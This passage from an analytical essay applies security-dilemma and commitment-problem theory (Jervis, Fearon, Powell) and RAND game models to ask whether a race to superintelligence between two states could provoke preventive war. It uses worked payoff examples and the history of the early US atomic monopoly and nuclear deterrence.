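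But the resemblance is only partial. A country that lost its bombers in a surprise attack could no longer retaliate, whereas A would still have its nuclear missiles if B destroyed its data centres. Jervis observed that although nobody can defend a city against nuclear weapons, they have much the same effect as a strong defence, because the attacker knows that he will be destroyed in turn. As long as A has missile submarines that B can't find, B can't conquer A without heavy losses, whatever it has done to A's AI industry. Software may also be easier to defend than it looks, since a government can use a capable AI system to find and repair flaws in its own networks before an enemy exploits them.

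Defence still has something like the advantage when the survival of nuclear-armed states is at stake, and A's ministers fear that superintelligence will remove it. They may be right, but they are again relying on the Dominance premise. So is anyone who says that AI has already put the great powers in Jervis's worst world. The ministers' position is worse if neither A nor any of its allies has nuclear weapons.

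It is hard to tell whether an AI system is meant for attack or defence. The system that designs B's medicines might also design weapons, and a satellite picture of the data centre won't show which it is doing. Nineteenth-century diplomats had a similar problem with railways, which carried grain in peacetime and troops in war. They paid most attention to lines with no commercial value, because only an army could want them. That test hardly works for a data centre, which nearly always has customers.

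The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga thought it was hopeless to distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones, since the answer depends on which end of the weapon one is looking at. Jervis replied that some weapons are more useful for one purpose than the other, even if the line between them is blurred. A fort, for example, can't be used to invade another country. He suggested that if both sides relied on missile submarines, a peaceful state could show its intentions by giving up research into hunting them. Some AI programmes are similarly easy to classify. A programme to repair hospital software threatens nobody, while a programme to track every submarine in the Pacific threatens every state that depends on them. A large general system is harder to classify because it might be able to do both jobs.

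### What the formal models assume

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked out when an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. In their model, two countries choose once, simultaneously, between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one of them will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly equivalent to advanced AI. The winner's payoff is F, for first, and the other country's is S, for second. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c because of the dangers of hasty development.

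Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(F − S) > c.

If F is 100, S is 40 and x is 0.3, accelerating alone is worth 0.2 × 60, or 12, before subtracting c. If c is 5, both countries accelerate, and each can expect 65 instead of the 70 it would get at the baseline pace. If c is 20, the game is a stag hunt again, with accelerating in place of hunting the rabbit. Mutual caution is stable because accelerating alone loses more than it gains. Mutual haste is also stable, because a country whose rival accelerates bears c either way and might as well accelerate too.

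The model therefore gives a condition for each game but does not show which one the United States and China are playing. Determining that requires estimates of c and F − S, and people who disagree about AI disagree about those values.

In a second version, the countries choose again in every round until one of them builds AGI, and earn smaller returns in the meantime. Both can then keep to the baseline pace, even if a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, because each threatens to accelerate permanently if the other ever accelerates. This works if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and if the countries earn more in the meantime when both are cautious than when both rush. Abraham and colleagues stress verification, because a country can't punish cheating that it can't see. The threat also weakens as AGI gets close, and with twelve months to go, A has very few rounds left in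 which to carry it out.

Both versions assume that the two countries have the same stakes and see the same risks, that no third country matters, and that one country rushing is as dangerous as both rushing. The most important omission here is that neither country can attack the other; each can only speed up. Adding seizure to the model would change both sides of the inequality. A successful raid might reduce the rival's chance of winning to almost nothing, which in the example would raise the temptation from 12 to 30, but c would then have to include the risk of a war.

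*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, does give the players a hostile move. It begins with a one-shot game between the United States and China in which mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, possible pre-emptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, and finds that each makes the competition worse. He finds conditions in which the two might cooperate on nonproliferation only when he adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of the technology.

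Root sets up the first game as a prisoner's dilemma, so mutual sabotage follows from the payoffs he has chosen and isn't evidence that Washington and Beijing have those payoffs. The result is still useful to A's ministers because it shows that two governments could wreck each other's projects even though both understood that they would be richer if they stopped. But sabotage only denies a rival its capability, so the result has little bearing on a state that wants to take B's capability and keep it. Repetition makes restraint easier to sustain in the model of Abraham and colleagues but harder in Root's, so repeated dealings between rivals don't always make them more restrained.

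In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers produced with RAND, Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make the strategic situation more stable. One question Perry World House put to its contributors was whether the greatest risks come from the race itself or from the ambiguous period before AGI arrives. If the ambiguity is what frightens governments, there is a case for getting through that period quickly, because uncertainty increases Schelling's multiplier. But a race that ends quickly also leaves less time to check a false alarm, and A's ministers will not be reassured if it becomes clear that B has won.

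### Does grabbing make a state safe?

A security dilemma explains why frightened governments seize things, but it doesn't follow that they are safer afterwards. In both games above, each state gets 1 if both seize, when it could have had 4. Even the 3 or 5 that A gets by seizing alone is based on the assumption that the seizure works and that A can keep what it takes.

Britain's experience in India shows how holding a territory can force a state to defend places well beyond it. Once Britain held India, it had to treat Russia as a neighbour and secure the sea routes, which meant keeping rivals away from South Africa and, later, Egypt. Arthur Balfour complained that every few years he found a new region Britain had to guard to protect the gateways of India, and that those gateways kept getting further from India. If A occupied chip factories in a third country, it would have to defend the factories,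 then the shipping lanes to them, then the firms that supply their machines, and each step would frighten another state.

A raid also removes the ambiguity that had protected A. While A was only building data centres, B could believe that they were for commerce, but nobody will believe that an attack on B's laboratories has a commercial purpose. Bismarck found after 1871 that his earlier wars had made other governments slow to trust him, even when he only wanted to keep things as they were.

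Still, a state can face a dilemma it did nothing to create. If B is going to seize, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by seizing, so A does better to seize even if both states would have been better off in other circumstances. Bismarck called preventive war suicide from fear of death, but he also said that no government that thought war inevitable would be foolish enough to let the enemy choose the moment. In the games I have described so far, the payoffs alone support his second remark.

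Real governments have more than two options, though, and some of those options change the game. Jervis thought the fear of being exploited, the 0 in the tables, drives the dilemma more than anything else. In about 1950, American officials argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Supporters said that catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Russians got the bomb first, while opponents thought the country's margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet lead. A state with such a margin can wait to see what its rival does.

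Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose building that margin for AI. They want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and prepare counters to AI-enabled weapons, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. In the stag hunt, suppose better defences raise A's payoff from 0 to 0.5 when A holds back and B seizes. A should then hold back if it thinks the chance that B will hold back is above one third, down from one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same change makes a difference only if B also hardens its own projects enough to push A's payoff from seizing alone below 4.

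The other approach is to change what each side expects. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, offers mutual restraint and assurance, along with resilience, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, argues that working with an enemy to prevent surprise attack is part of military policy, not a renunciation of it. In the late 1950s some American analysts even thought both sides would gain if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, because a rival that doesn't fear losing its forces has less reason to fire them early.

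A state can't reassure others with words alone, since a state that meant to attack would say the same things. The political scientists Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd have argued that states can show good intentions through costly signals, actions that a peaceful state would be willing to take but an aggressive one wouldn't.

A sacrifice by B can reassure A only if B would refuse to make it when planning to seize. Suppose A thinks there is only a 40 per cent chance that B will hold back, and is about to seize. If B can win A's trust, a peaceful B's payoff rises from 1 to 4, while a B that plans to seize while A holds back goes from 1 to 5. The deceiver gains more from A's trust, so it would accept any sacrifice that a peaceful B would accept if the sacrifice hurt both equally, and A couldn't tell them apart. But suppose B dismantles the forces it would need for a raid on A. This lowers a peaceful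 B's payoff by half a point and cuts what an aggressive B could get by seizing alone from 5 to half a point. The peaceful B still does better than before, with 3.5 instead of 1. The aggressive B would end up with 0.5 instead of 1, so it won't dismantle its forces. If B does dismantle them, A has evidence that B is peaceful.

B might stop developing AI to track A's submarines and let A verify that it has stopped. B could continue its medical research, but if it wanted to rule A, it would be giving up its best hope of escaping retaliation. A could do the same, and probably should go first if it is the one considering a raid. Jervis also recommends breaking a large bargain into small ones, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats on one.

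Reassurance can fail in two ways. First, B may really be an aggressor. Jervis blames British policy in the 1930s partly on oversensitivity to the security dilemma, which led Britain to treat Hitler as a man with limited grievances. A costly signal guards against this mistake only if A is prepared to conclude that B is an aggressor when B refuses to send one.

The second problem is specific to a technology as general as advanced AI. B can scrap its submarine-tracking programme today, but a superintelligent system might rebuild it in a week. From the signal, A would learn what B truly wanted when it sent it, but much less about what B, or B's next government, would want once the system was running. James Fearon's account of war begins from this gap between what a state sincerely promises now and what it will have reason to do later.

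## Shifting power and promises that cannot bind

A's ministers have a stronger argument for acting early than fear of B's intentions, and it holds even if B is peaceful, honest and perfectly understood. James Fearon set it out while working on a general puzzle about war.

War destroys things that both sides want. If two governments can foresee roughly how a war would end, they could agree to that outcome now and avoid the destruction. Suppose A and B dispute influence, trade and territory worth 1 in total. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself. War is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so both would do better with any peaceful split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7, which raises the question of why they would ever fight.

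Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, complained that the usual answers don't explain why states go to war when a deal would do less harm. The lack of a world government explains only why they are able to fight. He thought the security dilemma had the same gap, because it explains why A's weapons might frighten B into attacking but not why neither side offered terms first. He found the stag hunt equally unconvincing, since two governments that both prefer peace should be able to reach it by talking. This seems to underestimate how much reason real governments have to doubt what a rival tells them, but it is a fair challenge to the view that fear alone explains war.

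Fearon found two explanations that he thought held up. One is that governments have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. Before the war of 1904, Japan couldn't convince Russia of how good its forces were. The Russians would not have believed a boast, and explaining the war plan would have spoiled it. The other explanation is the commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides would prefer to war fails because one side will later be able to break it at no cost. (He also considered disputes over things that nobody can divide, but states can usually compensate each other in some other way.)

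### Bargaining with a state that is growing

To see how a commitment problem leads to war, suppose the dispute lasts indefinitely, with 1 at stake every year. The winner of a war controls everything from then on, but the damage lowers each side's payoff by 0.1 a year. Both governments value a gain next year at 0.9 of the same gain now, so 1 a year forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. War now gives A an average of 0.6 − 0.1, or 0.5 a year, which is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5.

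If A waits, its chance of winning falls to p next year and stays there. B doesn't want A to attack while B is still weak, so it may offer A everything in dispute for this year. It can't credibly offer as much for later years. From next year, B could get (1 − p) − 0.1 a year by fighting, and it won't accept less than that, whatever it has signed. This leaves at most p + 0.1 a year for A. The best peace that B can credibly promise is therefore worth

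1 + 0.9(p + 0.1)/0.1.

The limit on B's promise comes from *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006). If p is 0.2, the best peace is worth 3.7 to A, which is less than the 5 it gets from fighting, so A fights. If p is 0.4, the best peace is worth 5.5 and A doesn't fight. A's choice changes when p is about 0.34.

In this example, B would gladly promise A better terms, and may mean it. But both governments know that B will have no reason to keep the promise next year. This problem arises even though neither government is lying or has misjudged the other.

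The formula rests on a favorable assumption about B, that it will later let A have everything the two save by not fighting. In Fearon's version, the rising state, here B, keeps those savings and gives A just enough to stop it from fighting, which in this example is p − 0.1 a year.

| A's later chance of winning | Peace if B is as generous as it can credibly be | Peace if B takes all it can | War now |
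|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6.4 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 5 |

If B takes all it can, A fights whenever its later chance of winning is below about 0.54, so a small decline in that chance is enough to cause war.

A higher cost of war can still prevent it. If fighting costs A 0.3 a year instead of 0.1, war now is worth only 3, and A prefers a generous peace even when p is 0.2. But A still prefers war to a harsh peace. At that cost, A could not credibly threaten to fight later, so B could take everything from next year onwards, and peace would be worth only 1 to A.

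Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, whether or not it expects an attack. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but control of Gulf oil would have given it a great deal of bargaining power. If critics object that there is no evidence B will attack, A's ministers can therefore reply that their argument doesn't require any. But this makes it harder for them to say that A's survival is at stake. In the example with p at 0.2 and a generous B, A would still have 0.3 of what was in dispute every year. Those terms are poor, but many countries live with poor terms. A's survival would be at stake only if the shift in power were far more extreme.

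In 1914, German leaders feared that Russia's growing army would let it press harder in the Balkans and destabilise Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised to hold back, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. This problem made Berlin more willing to gamble, but Fearon doesn't claim that it caused the war by itself, since the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Levy also thinks preventive motives are rarely enough to start a war on their own.

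### Why the shift must be large and fast

Most countries rise and fall without anyone attacking them. Powell explains why with a condition that covers several kinds of commitment problem. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power within a single period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides together save by not fighting.

Suppose A's chance of winning still falls from 0.6 to 0.2, but by 0.1 a year over four years. B can now give A everything in dispute for four years instead of one, and 0.3 a year after that. This is worth about 5.4 to A, so A keeps the peace, even though it ends up as weak as it did when the decline took one year. A state that rises slowly can make large concessions for several years, but one that leaps ahead within a year, as A's ministers expect B to do, can offer only that year's concessions.

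B could also avoid a war by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon compares this to the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals gain some too. B could keep its AI project, but it would have to give A enough computing power, or enough access to its work, to keep A's later chance of winning high enough that A wouldn't fight. B would have to do this before finishing its own system, because nothing would bind it to keep a promise to share afterwards.

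Sharing a source of power can create a commitment problem of its own. In 1939, Stalin demanded some small islands from Finland to help defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which states that bargain over such assets never fight as long as each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly. War becomes possible when a concession makes the balance jump, as when one side gains a mountain pass. Chips are more like ordinary land, since B could ship them to A in monthly batches and stop if A misbehaved. Model weights are more like the pass, because B can't take them back once A has copied them.

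A, the declining state, has a commitment problem too. Fearon points out that if A could bind itself to fight next year instead of accepting worse terms, B, the rising state, would gain no leverage from its growth, and A would have no reason to attack early. But A will be weaker by then, and fighting will look worse than giving in, so B won't believe the threat.

Powell adds a reason for war that requires no shift in power. A state has to pay every year for the forces that deter an attack. Suppose A holds 0.6 of what is in dispute and must spend more than 0.1 a year to guard it. Peace is then worth less to A than the 5 it expects from war, even if the terms of peace never get worse. A minister might use this argument against a permanent AI arms race, but it holds only if war would remove the threat for good.

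### What B could promise about superintelligence

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies Fearon's two explanations to superintelligence. He calls the resulting attack pre-emptive, but by Levy's test it would be preventive. Private information is a problem because satellites can't show what a data centre is running, and developers may keep their best models to themselves for longer. Spies inside the leading project would reduce the uncertainty.

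Delaney thinks the commitment problem is more serious. States keep treaties partly because other countries would punish a breach with worse trade and less military cooperation. If B gains a decisive strategic advantage, nobody can punish it, so every treaty it signed beforehand depends on its goodwill. He notes that other countries might happily accept B's superintelligence if B could somehow guarantee to share the benefits and not to trample on them, but they can't accept it without that guarantee.

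How much this matters depends on the chance that superintelligence would give B such an advantage. Delaney puts it above 50 per cent for a country that develops the technology alone. A commenter on his essay, who had also studied the question, puts it below 10 per cent. Suppose B leaves A with nothing after this year if it gains the advantage, and the balance of power otherwise stays as it is. Peace is then worth 1 in the bad case and up to 7.3 in the good one. At a 50 per cent chance of the bad case, peace is worth 4.15 on average and A fights. At 10 per cent, it is worth 6.67 and A doesn't. A's choice changes at about 37 per cent, so two ministers who both accept Fearon's reasoning could still disagree about war if one accepts Delaney's estimate and the other his commenter's. Fearon, a contributor to Perry World House's collection, is among those who doubt that the shift would be so large.

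If war reduces A's payoff by 0.3 a year, the point at which A switches from peace to war rises to about 68 per cent, so A keeps the peace even at 50 per cent. A war between nuclear powers could reduce A's payoff far more.

Delaney proposes two kinds of remedy. The first is transparency about what the leading AI systems can do, which would reduce the problem of private information. He admits this could backfire, since a government that learns more about a rival's progress may become more frightened. The second is finding ways for a state to commit itself, and he names two he wants to investigate.

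Better lie detection, like a costly signal, could show whether B's leaders currently intend to keep a treaty, but not whether they will still want to later. In Fearon's argument, B isn't deceiving anyone about its current intentions.

Delaney's other idea is a superintelligent system that would refuse to help its country disempower other nations. He calls this constitutional AI, after a method of training models to follow a written set of principles. It fits the commitment problem much better because it would limit what B could do later instead of reporting what B wants now. But B would own the model, and whoever has the weights can usually train them further, so B's next government might remove the refusal. A would have to check that the refusal was real and that nobody in B could undo it, which no one has shown how to do for a rival's most secret system.

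### Which state would strike?

If the theory is right, a race to superintelligence looks very dangerous. But in the most direct study of the question, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios in which pressure to prevent a shift in power might lead to war, and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms.

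They judge the risk by four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from the RAND version of the paper: what kind of shift in power leaders expect, how well the available forms of preventive action would work, how much they would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. In the worked example, A's later chance of winning measures the shift, its present chance measures how well war would work, and the 0.1 is the cost. The example has no number for inevitability, but a minister who expects B to make extreme demands as soon as it can should use the harsher column of the table.

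In their view, the danger is greatest when leaders expect AI to quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, with a lasting benefit for whoever gets there first. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a state that is behind can still hope to catch up, which is consistent with Powell's point about speed. They also suggest dispersing and hardening data centres to make a preventive attack less likely to work.

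Much therefore depends on what leaders believe, whether or not they are right. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises on how the American government should respond to AGI. Participants who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. This would reduce the risk of preventive war, but a single convincing demonstration could end that protection.

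Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. One plausible reason is that a state that had AGI would know what the technology could do, and might have new weapons that made an attack easier. A state that was behind would have to attack based on a forecast.

This finding is awkward for A's ministers because if they seize B's capability and finish the system themselves, A becomes the state that is leaping ahead. Every other government can then make the same calculation about A, which has no better way to bind itself than B had.

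### The American monopoly, 1945–49

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. American leaders could see a large shift in power coming, but they didn't attack the Soviet Union while they had the monopoly.

*AI and the Probability of Conflict*, a forum post on how a leading power might react to a rival's AGI, names the mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell as supporters of a pre-emptive strike. The post also named the physicist Leo Szilard until a specialist on Szilard objected and the writer agreed that the evidence was too ambiguous.

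Russell's position was mostly a conditional threat. In the years after Hiroshima, he argued that the West should press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy while America still had its monopoly, and should be ready to go to war if Moscow refused, though he hoped it would give way. He later denied having supported preventive war, then admitted in a 1959 BBC interview that he had. Von Neumann seems to have been blunter. *Life* magazine's 1957 obituary reported that he had favoured striking before the Soviet Union had the bomb. In the obituary's best-known quotation, he asks why anyone who would bomb the Russians tomorrow shouldn't do it today, but he said this in 1950, after the monopoly had ended.

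The United States did try to bargain. In June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic production. The authority would inspect all countries, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned and existing weapons destroyed before the controls took effect, and the talks failed.

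That had many causes, including Stalin's determination to have his own bomb, but the quarrel over the order of steps was a commitment problem. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its project while America still had its weapons. Under the Soviet plan, America would have destroyed its weapons before anyone could check what Soviet laboratories were doing. Even after a fair exchange, American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb. A and B would face the same quarrel over which should stop or share first, and know-how would be just as hard to give up.

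Burdette and Demelash's variables explain much of why there was no attack. An attack might have failed. America had only about a dozen bombs in mid-1947 and about fifty a year later, and it knew little about where the Soviet project was. In May 1949, a military committee led by General Hubert Harmon concluded that an atomic offensive against seventy Soviet cities would not by itself make the country surrender. The losses would also have been enormous, since the Soviet army could probably have overrun much of Western Europe. Most officials did not think war was inevitable. They hoped to contain the Soviet Union until it changed, and many Americans found the idea of a surprise attack repugnant. When the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested a war to compel peace in August 1950, the administration disowned his speech, and President Truman rejected preventive war in a broadcast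 a few days later.

America's nuclear monopoly did not let it rule the rest of the world. America couldn't remove Soviet power from Eastern Europe, and Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948 although he had no bomb. The Soviet test did make the peace worse for America. It may have made Stalin bolder when he approved North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, and America eventually had to live with a rival that could destroy it. But the Soviet Union never gained the power to dictate terms, so a strike in 1948 would not have been America's last chance to avoid subjection.

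A defender of early action can rightly answer that the world was lucky, above all during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, and that a good outcome doesn't prove that the decision not to strike was wise. A small atomic arsenal in 1949 was also a much smaller threat than the one A's ministers fear from B. But America in 1948 was in a better position to strike than A would be, because the Soviet Union couldn't reply with nuclear weapons. If B has them, A would face a risk that Washington never faced during its monopoly.

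### Striking without knowing

In July 1949, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb the next month. American leaders didn't know how little time was left, so they never faced the choice that A's ministers think they face.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro make this kind of ignorance central to their account in *Known Unknowns* (2014). Power usually shifts because a government decides to build something, and it can decide not to. If A could see the decision at once and would strike in response, B would gain nothing by building, so the threat alone would keep the peace. War becomes likely when B might build in secret and finish before A finds out. A may then strike on ambiguous evidence, and sometimes it will hit a state that wasn't building anything. The paper's main example is the American invasion of Iraq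 in 2003.

The worked example can show how strong A's evidence would have to be. Suppose B is either secretly building a system that would cut A's later chance of winning to 0.2, or running an ordinary commercial data centre that would leave it at 0.6. If B offers as much as it can credibly promise, peace is worth 3.7 to A in the first case and 7.3 in the second. War is worth 5, so A should strike only if it thinks the chance of a secret project is above about 64 per cent. If better weapons raise the value of war to 5.5, the threshold drops to 50 per cent. A would then attack on weaker evidence and make more mistakes. Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely a state is to launch one against a country that isn't arming.

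Better information would protect a harmless B from such a mistake, but it wouldn't always prevent war. Powell observes that Britain went to war in 1939 because it had become more certain of what Hitler wanted and was unwilling to give it to him. If inspectors told A's ministers that the secret project was real and nearly finished, the ministers' estimate of the chance that it existed would rise from 64 per cent to 100, and by their own reasoning they would attack. The timing of inspections therefore matters a great deal. Inspectors may persuade B not to start a final training run if they arrive before it has committed itself to one, but they could set off the war if they arrive a month before the run ends.

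## Whether the first holder could dominate

The calculations about shifting power assumed that A's later chance of winning would fall to 0.2. Whether advanced AI would weaken A that much depends on what B could do with a lead and how long B could keep it.

### Three routes from a lead to rule

The first route is through weapons. The strategic monopoly that Hendrycks and colleagues describe would come from finding every submarine or stopping every missile, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* adds cyberattacks that disable a country's means of retaliating. In *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, Senate testimony drawn from a paper he wrote with Joel Predd, Mitre (2025) says AGI might produce a "wonder weapon", such as a system so good at finding holes in an enemy's cyber defences that a single strike leaves the enemy unable to strike back.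 The law and national security publication Lawfare adds that a state with such an advantage might want to attack before any rival had its own AGI.

The second route is economic. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, superintelligence might raise industrial productivity enough to change the international distribution of power. B would outgrow everyone else, then get its way by buying them off, outbuilding them or outlasting them.

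On the third route, AI does the research that produces better AI, so B's lead widens without B needing to take anything from others. This would speed up the other two routes, but it does not by itself give B power over A.

### Why nuclear deterrence might survive

James Fearon, whose theory of war is the source of the commitment problem argument, thinks a superintelligent system would not let one nuclear power rule another. In his chapter of Perry World House's collection, he suggests asking what such a system could not do, because nobody can usefully list what it could do.

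Fearon's test case is North Korea. Its population is about 7 per cent of America's and its economy is tiny, so before 1945 it would have been helpless against a determined great power unless it was allied with another. With nuclear weapons, it is quite safe from invasion. Fearon compares older wars between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war, and a weak state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a strong one.

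To escape the auction, B would have to destroy A's nuclear forces in one strike or stop almost everything A fired back. Fearon gives several reasons to doubt that AI could do either.

Some limits come from physics and chance. If A's generals choose a route by flipping a coin in a closed room, no amount of intelligence lets B predict the route before the order goes out. Hypersonic missiles could also change course at random, and inexpensive decoys would give B more objects to track. Fearon also cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from so many sensors may be beyond any possible computer.

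A first strike would also require B to find and destroy submarines, truck-mounted missiles, bombers and hidden caches within minutes. Suppose this takes 1,000 independent steps, each works 99.9 per cent of the time, and a single failure leaves A able to retaliate. The attack then succeeds with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If each step works 99.99 per cent of the time, the figure is about 90 per cent. B's planners would need to know which of these numbers was right but couldn't find out, because nobody can rehearse a surprise attack on another country's entire arsenal. AI could run better simulations, but these would rest on untested assumptions.

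In an interview with Rodriguez for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue that even a first strike that was 95 per cent effective would be an enormous gamble. Destroying 95 per cent of an arsenal of 600 warheads, roughly the size of China's, would leave 30.

Missile defence also doesn't stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Fearon notes that Russia, worried about American defences, has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross long distances on its own. A threatened state could smuggle small bombs into B's territory or hide weapons on the seabed. If B learned to detect submarines throughout the oceans, A could put its missile submarines in a large lake inside its own borders, where B's submarine hunters can't go.

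Fearon concludes that acquiring AGI would give a state only limited leverage over a nuclear-armed rival, though it could help the state take territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or marginal territory from one that has them. If he is right, B could dominate many states, since most have no nuclear weapons, but it would not have a decisive strategic advantage as long as one nuclear power could hold out. A non-nuclear A would have a better argument for Dominance, but it would be much less able to raid B and survive the response.

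### Could superintelligence get past these limits?

The simplest reply to Fearon is that a mind far beyond ours will find a way around any defence A thinks of. Fearon plays this out as a game against an imaginary opponent. When he proposes disconnecting the nuclear command system from all outside networks, the opponent replies that the AI will brainwash the officers who run it. Fearon admits that he has no answer to this, and that effective mind control would defeat his argument.

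But he points out that if AI can do anything that physics allows, no safeguard could make it safe to trust even one's own government with it. The rational course would then be to destroy all such work everywhere, and racing to get it first would make little sense. This is a serious problem for A's ministers, because the more powerful they claim B's system is in order to establish Dominance, the less reason anyone has, including A's own citizens, to let A take it over.

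Some formal work gets to Dominance by assuming it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the race to AGI with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, D the loss if it fails, I the cost of trying, and V the prize. The strike breaks even when

πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so V = (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

If D is 1,000 and I is 1, a state that is 95 per cent sure of success needs a prize of about 54, while one that is only 50 per cent sure needs about 1,002. Fear of retaliation deters attacks by raising the prize an attacker would need. The paper then removes retaliation from its model of the AGI race because it assumes the leader's domination would be absolute. The model can therefore show what follows if Dominance is true, but A's ministers can't use it as a reason to believe that Dominance is true.

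Pimpale (2026) gives a better reply in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, one that doesn't assume miraculous technology. He thinks the limits on a first strike have been mostly financial. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building missiles wins. A state far ahead in AI could automate most of the engineering, so its interceptors, radar satellites and underwater drones would become cheap while its rival's missiles stayed expensive. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and drones could then follow it. He suggests this could make a disarming strike realistic by the mid-2030s.

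His numbers don't quite support his conclusion. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten, which would bring a $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. To reverse the advantage, he imagines an interceptor at $100,000, a hundredfold cut. His evidence comes from the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend between 31 and 51 per cent of their money on production and launches and the rest on research, development and administration. If AI made all the other work free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require production costs to fall by between two-thirds and four-fifths. He argues that some of them could, since an instrument that sells for over $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts, and he expects larger savings in military work. A tenfold cut is therefore possible,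 but reversing the advantage would take a much larger one, and interceptors wouldn't stop Fearon's smuggled bombs at any price.

Speed is the harder problem for Fearon, whose argument relies on A having time to respond. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay by someone who expects superintelligence to transform warfare, points out that the major nuclear innovations came slowly enough for the other side to adapt. If America had suddenly acquired modern long-range missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to use them.

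Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have a simple model of this. They had rival AI systems in mind, but it works for states too. The leader wins if the time it needs to prepare an attack is shorter than its lead plus the time the other side needs to prepare a defence:

attack time < lead + defence time.

Suppose B is 12 months ahead of A and needs 36 months to build a missile shield. A is safe if it can restore its deterrent within 24 months of catching up. But if B's AI lets it build the shield in 10 months, B finishes before A catches up, however quickly A could have responded after that.

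The model is too pessimistic about nuclear powers, because it assumes that A has no defence until it builds one. A already has submarines at sea, and it can start adding decoys and hiding places today without superintelligence. Still, the condition shows that Fearon's argument depends on factories, satellites and fleets still taking years to build even when designs take days. He gives good reasons to expect this, since new weapons require thousands of decisions by people and organisations that disagree. Those reasons would not apply to a state that had automated both those decisions and its factories.

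*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* is close to Fearon on the case that people worry about most. It concludes that an American lead would probably not overcome China's deterrent, because China could use its own AI industry to adapt. The United States might outgrow Russia, which has almost no AI industry, until Russia collapsed as the Soviet Union did. Smaller nuclear powers would be even weaker.

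The Soviet example doesn't show that a state can rule a rival by outgrowing it. The Soviet Union fell apart, but Russia kept the weapons, and America never governed it. Economic growth also takes time to produce a large gap. If B's economy grew by 30 per cent a year and A's by 3, B's economy would take ten years to become about ten times as large relative to A's as it was at the start. North Korea has lived with a far wider gap. At most, B could expect to put A under pressure for a long period, during which A would have many chances to bargain or catch up.

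### How long leads have lasted

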